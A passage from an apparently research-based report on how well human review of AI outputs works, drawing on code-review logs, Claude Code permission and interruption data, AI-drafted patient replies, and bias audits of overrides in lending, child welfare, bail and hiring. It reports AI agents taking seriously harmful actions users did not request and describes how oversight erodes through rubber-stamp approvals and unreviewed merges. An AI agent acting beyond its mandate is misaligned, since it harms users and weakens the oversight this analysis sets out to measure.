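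METR started a new experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. In its February update, METR (2026) called the results an unreliable signal, mainly because more developers declined to take part if they had to do some work without AI. The people who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured gain too small. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among developers who had returned from the first trial and 4% less among new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero. Only nine developers had returned, and Lijo calculates a 25% reduction for them when counting total hours. A blog post, *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), rightly objects to claims that the follow-up found an 18% productivity boost. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are very weak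 evidence of how much more.

### When an expert reviews every output

In OpenAI's GDPval, published in 2025, experts compare AI models' output on work tasks from many occupations with another expert's work. OpenAI's announcement described frontier models as roughly 100 times faster than experts. That figure compares AI alone with a person alone, and it counts only the time the model takes to produce a draft.

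The GDPval paper also estimates the gain if an expert reviews every output. Lijo gives the figures for GPT-5. An expert takes 404 minutes to do an average task by hand and 109 minutes to review a draft, which the model writes in about 4.5 minutes. The estimate counts a draft as acceptable only if graders preferred it to the expert's work, which they did 39% of the time.

If the expert tries the model once and redoes the task by hand whenever the draft fails, the average time is

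4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

which is 1.12 times as fast as working by hand. If the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is acceptable, each attempt takes 113.5 minutes and 39% of attempts succeed. The average is then 113.5 ÷ 0.39 = 291 minutes, or 1.39 times as fast.

The low acceptance rate and the assumption that a failed draft is worthless both lower the estimate. An expert could often fix a weak draft in less than 404 minutes. If every fix took no time, the gain would be 3.56 times, so Lijo puts the true gain for one attempt between 1.12 and 3.56 times.

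A newer model that produces better drafts would raise the gain within that range. If experts accepted 80% of drafts, for instance, one attempt would be about 2.1 times as fast as working by hand. But as long as an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing each draft, the gain can't exceed 404 ÷ 109, or about 3.7 times.

All of these figures are calculated, because nobody timed experts going through the whole process. They also assume that reviewers never approve a bad draft. Nobody audited the finished work, so GDPval can't show whether the AI and its reviewer together make more or fewer errors than an expert working alone. It therefore supplies only the time side of the net value formula.

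## Records from systems in use: approval, review coverage and reviewer load

Trials compare workflows under conditions that researchers choose, while review software logs ordinary work over many months. Researchers can use these logs to see what happens when the number of outputs grows faster than the number of reviewers.

Logs record who decided what and when, but not whether the reviewer was paying attention or was right. Review time is usually measured as the time between two clicks, so it includes interruptions such as phone calls. A record that somebody reviewed an output can also be generated automatically. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, describe a health system whose software adds a sentence to AI-drafted messages by default, stating that the physician "reviewed and edited"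 them. Because the sentence is added by default, it is not evidence that the physician edited the message.

### A target of twice as many code changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company through a large increase in AI use. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set several hundred staff the goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews, and merging adds it to the shared code.

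The records cover 196,212 changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Developers who took up AI early were already much more productive than the rest, so comparing users with non-users would have overstated AI's effect. He and colleagues instead measured how each developer's monthly output changed after they started using AI, and compared that change with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. If a developer's output rises by 30% and the colleagues' output rises by 10%, the estimated effect of AI is an increase of about 18% (1.30 ÷ 1.10). Economists call this a difference-in-differences design, and it is "staggered" because people start at different times. The main analysis used the 564 developers with at least three active months, of whom 113 never adopted the tools.

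Average output rose from 21.2 changes per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month. The main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. About 12% came when a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

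The median change grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But nobody measured the value of the extra code, and spending per change on the main AI tool rose more than tenfold. Because the company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

### Who reviewed the extra changes

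The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so the number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of all changes | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
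| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The percentages understate the increase in code that no human reviewed, because the total number of changes also grew. For every 100 changes in early 2025, the company had about 310 at the end of the period. On that scale, the number without any human review rose from 11 to about 99, and the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65.

The load per reviewer doubled when measured as all changes divided by all reviewers. People reviewed a smaller share of changes than before, so the number of human-reviewed changes per reviewer rose less, to about 1.6 times its earlier level. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so these figures can't show how many of the extra approvals were careless.

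Bots wrote about 38% of the company's review entries and half of its comments, which makes such records easy to misread. A bot can respond within seconds, so counting it as the first reviewer would make it seem that almost nothing waited for review. He and colleagues began timing at the first response from a person other than the author.

The company's turnaround times could also mislead a manager into thinking reviewers had caught up. The time within which 90% of merged changes went from first saved work to merge peaked at about 66 hours in 2025, then fell because more changes were merged without a human comment. For changes that did receive one, the same measure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

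### Why merges and reverts looked normal

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of changes that were not merged rose from 9% to 15%. The larger problem is that merge rates from the start and end of the period are not comparable, because the meaning of a merge changed. At the start, it usually meant that a colleague had accepted the change. By the end, about a third of changes had no human review, and the company had begun to let AI review approve some of them automatically. Easier approval also raises the number of merged changes per engineer, which the company had chosen as its target.

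Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, are more informative because they happen after the merge. If reviewers had let many more serious defects through, reverts should have made up a larger share of all changes. Their share fell slightly, because reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level while all changes per developer rose to 1.8 times. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

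The revert rate is weak evidence that quality held up, because a defect leads to a revert only if somebody notices it and undoes the change instead of repairing it. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, while new features rose to 2.1 times. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones. Part of the increase may also come from AI tools writing clearer titles, which makes fixes easier to identify.

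They therefore checked what developers did in the week after merging a change. If the change was AI-written, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to start a bug fix in the same project, but also 4.8 points more likely to start a new feature, so they were mostly busier overall. After adjustment, the remaining difference was 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. The check misses fixes by other people and defects that take months to surface.

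The revert figures also can't show whether AI-written changes fail more often than others, because the study recorded whether AI wrote the revert, not whether it wrote the code being reverted. A blind audit of merged changes, some with human review and some without, would have answered the question more directly.

### Public projects: more review or less?

Two studies of public code on GitHub seem to conflict on whether people review AI-written code.

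*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) measures reviews of code changes at 224 organisations that develop AI, as a rough sign of human attention. By the second quarter of 2026, at least 17% of the changes carried traces of AI authorship. People reviewed about 80% of the other changes throughout the study, and the review rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower.

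*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed the history of 2,860 public projects. The share of merged AI-agent changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026. The share for merged human-written changes was steady at about 14%.

Bodkin and colleagues chose projects by prominent AI developers, while Agarwal and colleagues sampled projects with at least ten stars (users' bookmarks) and at least one agent-written change. Some of the decline in the second group could come from stricter projects adopting agents later, rather than from early adopters changing their habits.

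They also count reviewers differently. If a developer asks an agent for a change and then checks it, Agarwal and colleagues count that as human review. Bodkin and colleagues don't count a review by the account that submitted the change. Agarwal and colleagues' breakdown shows how much this matters:

| Who took part in the review | Agent-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| No person | 34.5% | 30.5% |
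| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

These figures give every project equal weight and cover the whole period, so the top row is higher than the 12% and 14% for February 2026. If the person who ran the agent counts as an independent reviewer, 65.5% of agent-written changes had independent review, compared with 48% of human-written ones. If that person counts as the author, the agent-written share is 25.4%. The person who ran the agent can check independently for the AI's mistakes, but is less likely to notice that their own instructions were wrong.

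The method of averaging makes a similar difference. Counting every change equally, people reviewed 61.9% of the AI-written changes in Bodkin and colleagues' data in February 2026 and 79.8% of the rest. Weighting projects by their number of regular contributors instead nearly closes the gap, with rates of 74.6% and 76.3%. The unweighted rate for AI-written changes is lower because some projects merged a lot of AI-written code with little review. That rate is the better measure of how much code people didn't review, while the weighted rate better reflects what developers typically do.

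Mass submissions also complicate the totals. Bodkin and colleagues treated 42 accounts separately because each had at least 300 changes merged in a single quarter, which suggests automation but doesn't prove the use of AI. People reviewed about 77% of all merged changes in March 2024 and 72% in March 2026. Without those accounts, the figure was 78% in both months. Overall coverage fell because these accounts submitted a larger share of the changes and people reviewed fewer of theirs.

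None of this contradicts what happened at the company, where AI-written changes were about as likely to get human review as other changes by the same author in the same month. Coverage fell because review became rarer for both. An organisation that only compares AI-written with human-written work would miss such a decline.

Comments also declined for both kinds of change in Bodkin and colleagues' study. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-written changes as they had on code in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. Some of those other changes were probably AI-written too, since many tools leave no trace. Longer changes also lower this measure, even if reviewers write the same number of comments on each change. At the company's median sizes of 35 and 61 lines, one comment per change would be 29 and 16 comments per thousand lines. Reviewers therefore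 commented less per line, but not necessarily less per change.

### Permission requests, plans and interruptions

Approval rates for AI agents in use have the same problem. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Anthropic sees the 97% as a sign that many people approve requests without reading them. Its experiment with a planted dangerous command supports that view, but the approval rate alone doesn't, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

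A user may turn down a sound plan because they want a different approach to the task, so the 39% doesn't mean that people check plans thirteen times as carefully, either.

The rejection rate also depends on which requests users still see. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without approval. Suppose a user rejects 30 of 1,000 requests, or 3%, and then lets 800 of those commands run automatically because they are routine. If the user still rejects the same 30, the rate rises to 15%, even though the user is reviewing no more carefully.

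Anthropic also looked for harm in sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those where an automated check replaced most approval requests. These figures come closer to measuring review quality than approval rates do. However, users generally choose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the figures leave out harmful sessions that the system failed to flag.

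The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic analysis of how new and experienced users supervise Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users.

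Experienced users use automatic approval more, which suggests they supervise less, but they also interrupt more often, which suggests the opposite. Anthropic's explanation is that they stop approving each step and instead step in when something goes wrong, moving from being "in the loop" to "on the loop". That is plausible, but the two rates aren't enough to confirm it, because a session without approvals or interruptions looks the same whether the user was watching a reliable agent or not watching at all.

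Users also interrupt agents for reasons unrelated to errors. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. If experienced users interrupt for similar reasons, they do so to inform or correct the agent in only about 3% of its work steps.

### AI-drafted messages to patients

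Hospitals use AI drafts partly hoping to save physicians time. Tai-Seale and colleagues tested whether the drafts do so in live use at UC San Diego Health in 2023. They randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians to receive drafts immediately or three weeks later, and used 70 colleagues without drafts as a further comparison. The logs covered 10,679 replies.

Access to drafts did not save a noticeable amount of time. It raised reading time by an estimated 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%). Reply time fell by 5.9%, which could be chance, and replies became 17.9% longer. Typical times were about 26 seconds for reading and 70 for replying, so these changes come to about 6 more seconds of reading and 4 fewer of replying.

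Reading time runs from opening the message to choosing "Start with Draft" or a blank reply, and reply time runs from that click until sending. Physicians could see the draft before they chose, so checking it counted as reading time. A hospital that measured only reply time would leave out much of the review.

The increase in reading time is also less certain than the estimate suggests. Over the first three weeks, the median rose from 26 to 31 seconds in the group that received drafts immediately, but it also rose from 25 to 29 seconds in the group still waiting for them. Perhaps the volunteers read more carefully because they knew they were in a study.

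Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks and found no significant change in the time they spent. The average clinician used a draft for 20% of the replies where one was available. The rate across all clinicians' replies combined was about 14%, because busy clinicians count for more in that figure and tended to use drafts for a smaller share of their replies.

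A draft counts as used if the clinician clicked "Start with Draft". A clinician who read the draft, took its advice and typed a new reply counts as not having used it. The click is also weak evidence of how much of the draft the clinician kept. In one of Tai-Seale and colleagues' examples, the draft offered to prescribe a new dose of a medicine. The physician kept the pleasantries but questioned the dose, warning that it was fairly high. The draft had 160 words and the reply 173, so the change in length doesn't show the most important correction.

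### What reviewers say

The Stanford clinicians' average score for the mental load of handling messages fell from 61 before the pilot to 47 out of 100 after it, and they also reported less exhaustion. They agreed about as strongly after the pilot as before it that the drafts saved time, although the logs showed that replies took an average of 12 seconds longer, a difference that could be due to chance.

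Both can be partly right, since editing a draft may be less tiring than writing from scratch even if it takes as long. But only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed both surveys, and there was no comparison group. A team should ask its reviewers about workload but use the logs to measure time savings.

What software developers say about workload matches their logs more closely. Agarwal and colleagues used an AI model to help analyse 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review. A common complaint was that agents write code faster than people can review it, which also happened at the company in He and colleagues' study. These texts over-represent early adopters and firms with something to sell, so they can't show how many developers have the problem.

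Developers also worry that they no longer understand the code they approve, and review logs don't measure whether they do. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". He is quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, who propose having auditors ask developers to explain selected pieces of work without help from AI.

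## Correction records examined for bias

When outputs concern people, a team can use its review log to compare how often reviewers change outputs about each group. A higher rate for one group could mean that the model makes more mistakes about that group and reviewers correct them, or that biased reviewers are changing sound outputs. Equal rates don't rule out bias, because reviewers may check one group's outputs less carefully and miss its errors.

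### Two groups with different override rates

Suppose a bank's AI system recommends whether to grant loans. Reviewers check 500 recommendations about applicants in group A and 500 about applicants in group B, and auditors then check all 1,000 blind.

| Per 500 outputs | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 60 | 20 |
| Caught | 45 (75%) | 10 (50%) |
| Missed errors | 15 | 10 |
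| False corrections | 5 (1.1%) | 15 (3.1%) |
| **Overrides** | **50 (10%)** | **25 (5%)** |
| **Wrong after review** | **20 (4%)** | **25 (5%)** |

Group B gets worse reviewing than group A, but the review log doesn't show this because it records only the number of overrides. Reviewers miss half of the model's errors about group B and are almost three times as likely to change a correct recommendation as they are for group A. They override group A's recommendations twice as often, which would probably worry a manager who saw only the log, but the model makes three times as many mistakes about group A and reviewers fix most of them. If every false correction makes a right output wrong, review cuts group A's wrong results from 60 to 20 but raises group B's from 20 to 25.

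The number of overrides also doesn't show who benefits. If all 15 false corrections in group B change "grant" to "refuse", 15 creditworthy people lose a loan. If they all change "refuse" to "grant", the bank lends to 15 people it should have refused. For numerical outputs, the average edit should keep its plus or minus sign. Otherwise, raising 20 credit limits by £500 in one group looks the same as lowering 20 by £500 in the other.

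Auditors also need to agree on what a fair decision would have been. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that there is no stable understanding of what the unbiased outcome is for an important part of oversight work. It concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only viable way to prove that automation bias occurred.

Small counts also make the comparisons uncertain, even in this complete audit. The catch rates differ by 25 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 25 points, and the false correction rates differ by 2.0 points, with a margin of 1.8. The override rates differ by 5 points, with a margin of 3.3, which makes this difference the most statistically secure of the three, although it is the most misleading. Most teams would audit far fewer outputs. A sample of 100 approvals from each group would contain about three missed errors for group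 A and two for group B, too few to compare.

### Separating strict reviewers from difficult cases

A reviewer with a high override rate may be strict or may receive the worst outputs. If software assigns outputs at random, every reviewer gets roughly the same mix of outputs, and lasting differences between override rates come from the reviewers.

Suppose ten reviewers each handle 50 of group B's outputs, and nine override two each while one overrides seven. That one reviewer accounts for more than a quarter of the group's 25 overrides. But if all ten had the same 5% chance of overriding any output, there would be about an 11% chance that at least one would reach seven. The manager should look at more cases before drawing a conclusion about that person.

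Overlapping double review is more precise. Two people independently judge the same outputs, so differences in their judgments cannot come from differences in the cases. In the earlier example, having a second person review a random 10% of outputs would add 5 hours to Team A's 50.

Not every pair of reviewers has to share outputs. If X overlaps with Y, and Y with Z, a statistical model can place all three on one scale:

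log odds of an override = doubtfulness of the output + severity of the reviewer

The odds of an override are the chance of an override divided by the chance of an approval. Suppose a strict reviewer's odds are always twice a lenient reviewer's. If the lenient reviewer overrides an output 10% of the time, the odds are 1:9 for the lenient reviewer and 2:9 for the strict one, so the strict reviewer overrides it 18% of the time. On a more doubtful output that the lenient reviewer overrides 50% of the time, the same difference in severity means the strict reviewer overrides it 67% of the time. Testing organisations use similar models to adjust for strict and lenient examiners. To look for bias, an analyst adds a term to the model for each reviewer's extra severity towards one group.

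These models only compare reviewers with each other. If all reviewers are equally hard on group B, the model will rate group B's outputs as more doubtful and detect no bias. An audit can reveal a shared bias, as long as the auditors don't share it. Matched cases can also reveal it, such as two copies of a loan file that differ only in the applicant's name. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) uses a related design in a laboratory experiment on parole. Participants decided 16 cases that differed in the prisoner's sex, ethnicity and reoffending, and in the AI's recommendation.

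### Outcomes that nobody can observe

A bank learns whether applicants would repay only if it lends to them. If reviewers wrongly refuse 15 applicants, the bank's later records won't show the mistake. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem because the decision determines which cases have an outcome. It resembles the problem of auditing only a team's overrides, but it is harder to fix because an auditor can't look up whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

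Random assignment also helps estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose a lenient reviewer approves 90 of 100 applicants, of whom 81 repay, and a strict reviewer approves 80 from a similar 100, of whom 74 repay. If the strict reviewer would refuse everyone the lenient one refuses, then about seven of the ten additional people the strict reviewer refused would have repaid, and about three would have defaulted. The calculation doesn't cover applicants whom even the lenient reviewer refuses. The bank could learn about them by lending to a small random share of them, or it could look for an outcome that exists for every applicant, whatever the reviewer decided.

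### Deciding which families to investigate

Child-protection agencies in the United States receive more reports of possible abuse or neglect than they can investigate. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its hotline workers a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on the risk that a child will be placed outside the home or reported again. If the risk of placement is high enough, the tool marks an investigation as mandatory, although a worker can decline one with a supervisor's approval.

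A software fault sometimes caused workers to see a score that was too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and analysed 27,575 records from 2015 to 2017. Workers investigated 66% of all cases that the tool marked as mandatory, but 57% of those it had marked by mistake. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. They could still use the call and the family's records, which contained information that the faulty score lacked.

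This is good evidence that reviewers can correct a model's errors, though 57% of the mistaken "mandatory" labels still led to an investigation. The errors were also measured against the score that the tool should have shown, which may itself have been wrong about the child. De-Arteaga and colleagues also checked what investigators later decided. Among investigations with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case in more than half of those with an underestimated score and in 15% of the others. However, these outcomes cover only investigated families, and nobody knows what an investigator would have found in the families that were not investigated.

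After the tool arrived, the agency investigated a slightly smaller share of Black children and a slightly larger share of white children. In a 2022 study of the same tool, Cheng and colleagues concluded that workers had reduced its racial disparities. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) then reran the study's quantitative analyses with better data from the county in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*.

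| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Workers with the tool had a gap 10.8 points smaller than the tool would have had alone, but only 0.7 points smaller than their own gap before the tool was introduced. They kept the tool from widening the disparity but hardly narrowed the existing one. The tool's own gap depends on a hypothetical rule under which the county would investigate every high-scoring child. That would be 58% of all children, which is more than workers investigated.

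The new data reversed another result. In the original analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than workers using it, at 51.0% against 46.5%. In the new analysis, workers using the tool were slightly more accurate, at 50.4% against 48.4%. The old data contained errors in the variable that identified individual children, and the county also recommended different rules for excluding cases. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about whether the tool alone or workers using it are more accurate. Accuracy is also difficult to measure because an investigation can lead to the placement that the tool is meant to predict.

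Stronger evidence comes from a Colorado trial reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), which randomly assigned the households of 4,681 children so that teams of social workers could see a similar risk score for some families but not others. The trial measured harm from statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. This avoids much of the selective labels problem, although hospital records don't capture all abuse.

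Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries, a result just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also improved, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).

Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median risk than other children with similar risk, but with it the rates were comparable. In this case, the tool seems to have corrected a bias in the reviewers. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and the smallest subgroup in the comparison had 23. Siblings share a decision, and the average report covered 2.2 children, so those 23 could come from about ten families. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also shrank by half or more, but that could be chance. An earlier version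 of the paper reported a highly significant joint test for these gaps, but that result came from a software error.

Grimon and Mills also simulated following the scores without human judgment. This would have increased the disproportionate investigation of Hispanic and low-income children, so workers probably corrected the tool as well.

### Judges who depart from risk scores

Overrides have widened racial gaps in some courts. As De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise, Alex Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky found that the racial gap in incarceration grew after judges began to receive risk scores. Judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more closely.

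Differences between counties can produce a racial gap in release rates even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. Suppose judges release 90% of low-risk defendants in one county and 60% in another, regardless of race. If 80% of white low-risk defendants appear in the first county and 80% of Black ones in the second, judges will release 84% of the white defendants and 66% of the Black ones. An analyst who compared decisions only within each county would find no bias, but the 18-point gap would still affect people's lives. The remedy would be a more consistent policy across counties rather than replacing an individual judge.

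A departure from a risk score isn't necessarily a mistake. In their study of felony sentencing in Virginia, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges tended to be lenient with young defendants, although youth raises the predicted risk of reoffending. A judge may think young people deserve lighter sentences. Those decisions would look like false corrections to an auditor who measured only reoffending.

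### Hiring and lending

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tests whether reviewers stop an AI system from discriminating. Their 2023 experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. Participants' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done in an earlier task.

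About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men. The rest received them from a "fair" AI that ignored both characteristics. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants' oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic AI. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Before choosing, German participants tended to say they preferred German applicants, and Italian participants tended to say they preferred Italian ones. Participants overrode the fair AI in line with such preferences. The experiment therefore found that reviewers both missed bias in the model and added bias of their own. Comparing override rates would have revealed neither problem,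 because participants overrode both AIs at about the same rate.

The sums of money were small and the applicants were strangers, so people might behave differently when hiring a colleague. But in follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data about their own performance and possible biases. Another possible remedy is a test designed to detect subconscious bias. In a University of Washington hiring experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants took such a test first, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

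Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, did somewhat better. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. For each job, an AI system suggested 100 candidates, and the recruiter could look through them or go straight to a manual search. The search results hid names, photos and gender. Kaya and Bogers divided the selection rate for women by the rate for men, with both rates calculated over all available CVs, so 1 means parity.

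| Candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| AI's top suggestions, all jobs | 0.70 |
| Contacted from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Contacted through manual search after checking the list | 0.88 |

For jobs where recruiters checked the list, the AI's top suggestions had a ratio of 0.71. The recruiters' choices from the list raised it to 0.79, which closed a little over a quarter of the gap to parity.

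The higher ratio in later searches might mean that seeing the AI's list prompted recruiters to look more widely, as Kaya and Bogers suggest. But recruiters chose when to use the list, partly according to a job's difficulty and industry, so differences between jobs may explain some of the increase. The ratio also compares candidates with the whole CV database and doesn't show whether recruiters chose the right people. Jobindex learns what candidates think of a job only if it contacts them, and only 29% of those contacted replied. Nobody knows how suitable the women recruiters passed over would have been. The company had trained its AI on earlier feedback of this kind, so past choices also determined which examples the AI could learn from.

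### Code from newcomers

Reviewers may also check work less carefully depending on who submits it. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, studied pull requests to open-source projects and ranked contributors by code ownership, meaning how much of a project's existing code they had written. Their counts give the following shares of merged changes that received no comment or review from anyone except the submitter or a bot:

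| Contributor | AI-assisted changes | Human-only changes |
|---|---|---|
| Top half of code owners | 61% | 15% |
| Lower half of code owners | 58% | 23% |
| No code ownership | 87% | 23% |

AI-assisted changes from contributors without ownership also merged fastest, in about four hours on average, compared with about a day for those from the top half of owners. Gao and colleagues describe this as the opposite of the pattern for human-only changes, where contributors without ownership receive the most feedback. On human-only changes, these contributors did receive the most comments and reviews on average, but they were also more likely than the top owners to receive no feedback at all.

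The difference may arise because contributors without ownership use AI mainly for small, safe fixes. The study didn't compare changes of the same type. It also measured ownership just before each project's first AI-assisted change, so a developer who joined later counts as having no ownership, even after months of regular work.

Reviewers describe their habits differently. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with code-review experience, who said their willingness to review AI-written code depended on whether somebody had tested it, could explain it and would take responsibility for it after the merge. The paper also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. That analysis covers only changes that somebody discussed, so it doesn't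 contradict the table.

As with the company's code changes, only a blind audit could show whether reviewers missed more errors. The audit would have to compare changes of similar size and type from contributors with and without ownership.

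## Records across model versions: measuring whether the system learns

When a developer retrains a model on reviewers' corrections, a lower correction rate for the next version is weak evidence that the model has learned. People expect retraining to reduce corrections, but as earlier examples showed, the rate can also fall because reviewers have sped up or are catching fewer errors. Between versions, the cases may also have become easier, the routing rule may have started sending different outputs to reviewers, or a new guideline may allow what the old one prohibited.

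### A better model with a higher correction rate

Suppose version 1 of a model handles 600 easy cases and 400 hard ones, and reviewers check every output. When version 2 arrives, the team stops reviewing outputs for easy cases because those outputs rarely need correction.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on 600 easy cases | 12 (2%) | 6 (1%) |
| Wrong on 400 hard cases | 88 (22%) | 44 (11%) |
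| Wrong in total | 100 (10%) | 50 (5%) |
| Outputs reviewed | 1,000 | 400 |
| **Reviewed outputs that need correction** | **10%** | **11%** |

Version 2 makes half as many errors on both kinds of case, but a larger share of the reviewed outputs needs correction. If reviewers catch 60% of errors and change 2% of correct outputs, as Team A's do, the override rate rises from 7.8% to 8.4%.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that the model has learned when only the mix of cases has changed. If version 1 stays in use and hard cases fall from 40% to 20% of the total, the share of outputs that need correction drops from 10% to 6%.

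The team can avoid both mistakes by measuring error rates separately for easy and hard cases, then weighting them by the same mix for each version. With the original mix, version 2's error rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 11% = 5%. This works only if somebody still reviews some easy cases. A random 5% of the easy cases is 30 outputs, and at an error rate of 1% there is a 74% chance that none of the 30 is wrong. The team would have to combine many batches to tell 1% from 2%.

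The definition of a hard case also has to stay the same across versions. If cases are classed as hard based on the model's own confidence, a new version will class them differently, and the rates for each group will no longer be comparable.

### Designs that separate the causes

| Design | What stays the same | What a difference points to |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions answer a reference set | Cases and correct answers | The model |
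| One queue mixes both versions at random | Case mix, guidelines, reviewers | The model, or how convincing its outputs are |
| Reviewers judge earlier outputs again | The outputs | The reviewers or the guidelines |

A reference set gives the most direct comparison, as long as the developer keeps its cases, near-copies of them, and reviewers' corrections of them out of the training data. A model that has seen the answers can repeat them without having learned anything general. In the Hindustan Times column cited earlier, Tallam points out that cases a model has never seen are not necessarily representative of its daily work. She advises buyers to ask when the supplier last refreshed the set against live traffic. A refresh makes old scores useless for comparison, so the team has to run the old model version on the new cases too. The same applies when a new guideline changes some of the correct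 answers.

In a mixed queue, software randomly chooses which version answers each new case, and reviewers don't know which one they are seeing. The rule for sending outputs to reviewers must not depend on the version. If outputs go to reviewers when confidence is low, and version 2 has higher confidence scores, reviewers will see fewer of its outputs, and harder ones. The queue also has to be fairly long. If version 2 halves Team A's model error rate and lowers the override rate from 7.8% to 4.9%, the team needs about 1,100 outputs from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

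Repeat review can help explain the drop described earlier, in which Team A's overrides fell from 78 to 49 per 1,000 outputs. The team can randomly reassign the original 1,000 outputs to reviewers who haven't seen them. If reviewers now override about 49 of them, the reviewers or their guidelines have changed. If they still override about 78, the new outputs probably contain fewer errors, and the team can use a reference set to check whether the model improved or the cases became easier.

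Whatever the design, the team should report results by type of error. Suppose version 1 makes 80 wording mistakes and 20 dosage mistakes, and version 2 makes 20 wording mistakes and 30 dosage mistakes. Total errors have halved, but patients are at greater risk. Edit distance could make the improvement look even larger, as the earlier dose example suggests.

### New errors after an update

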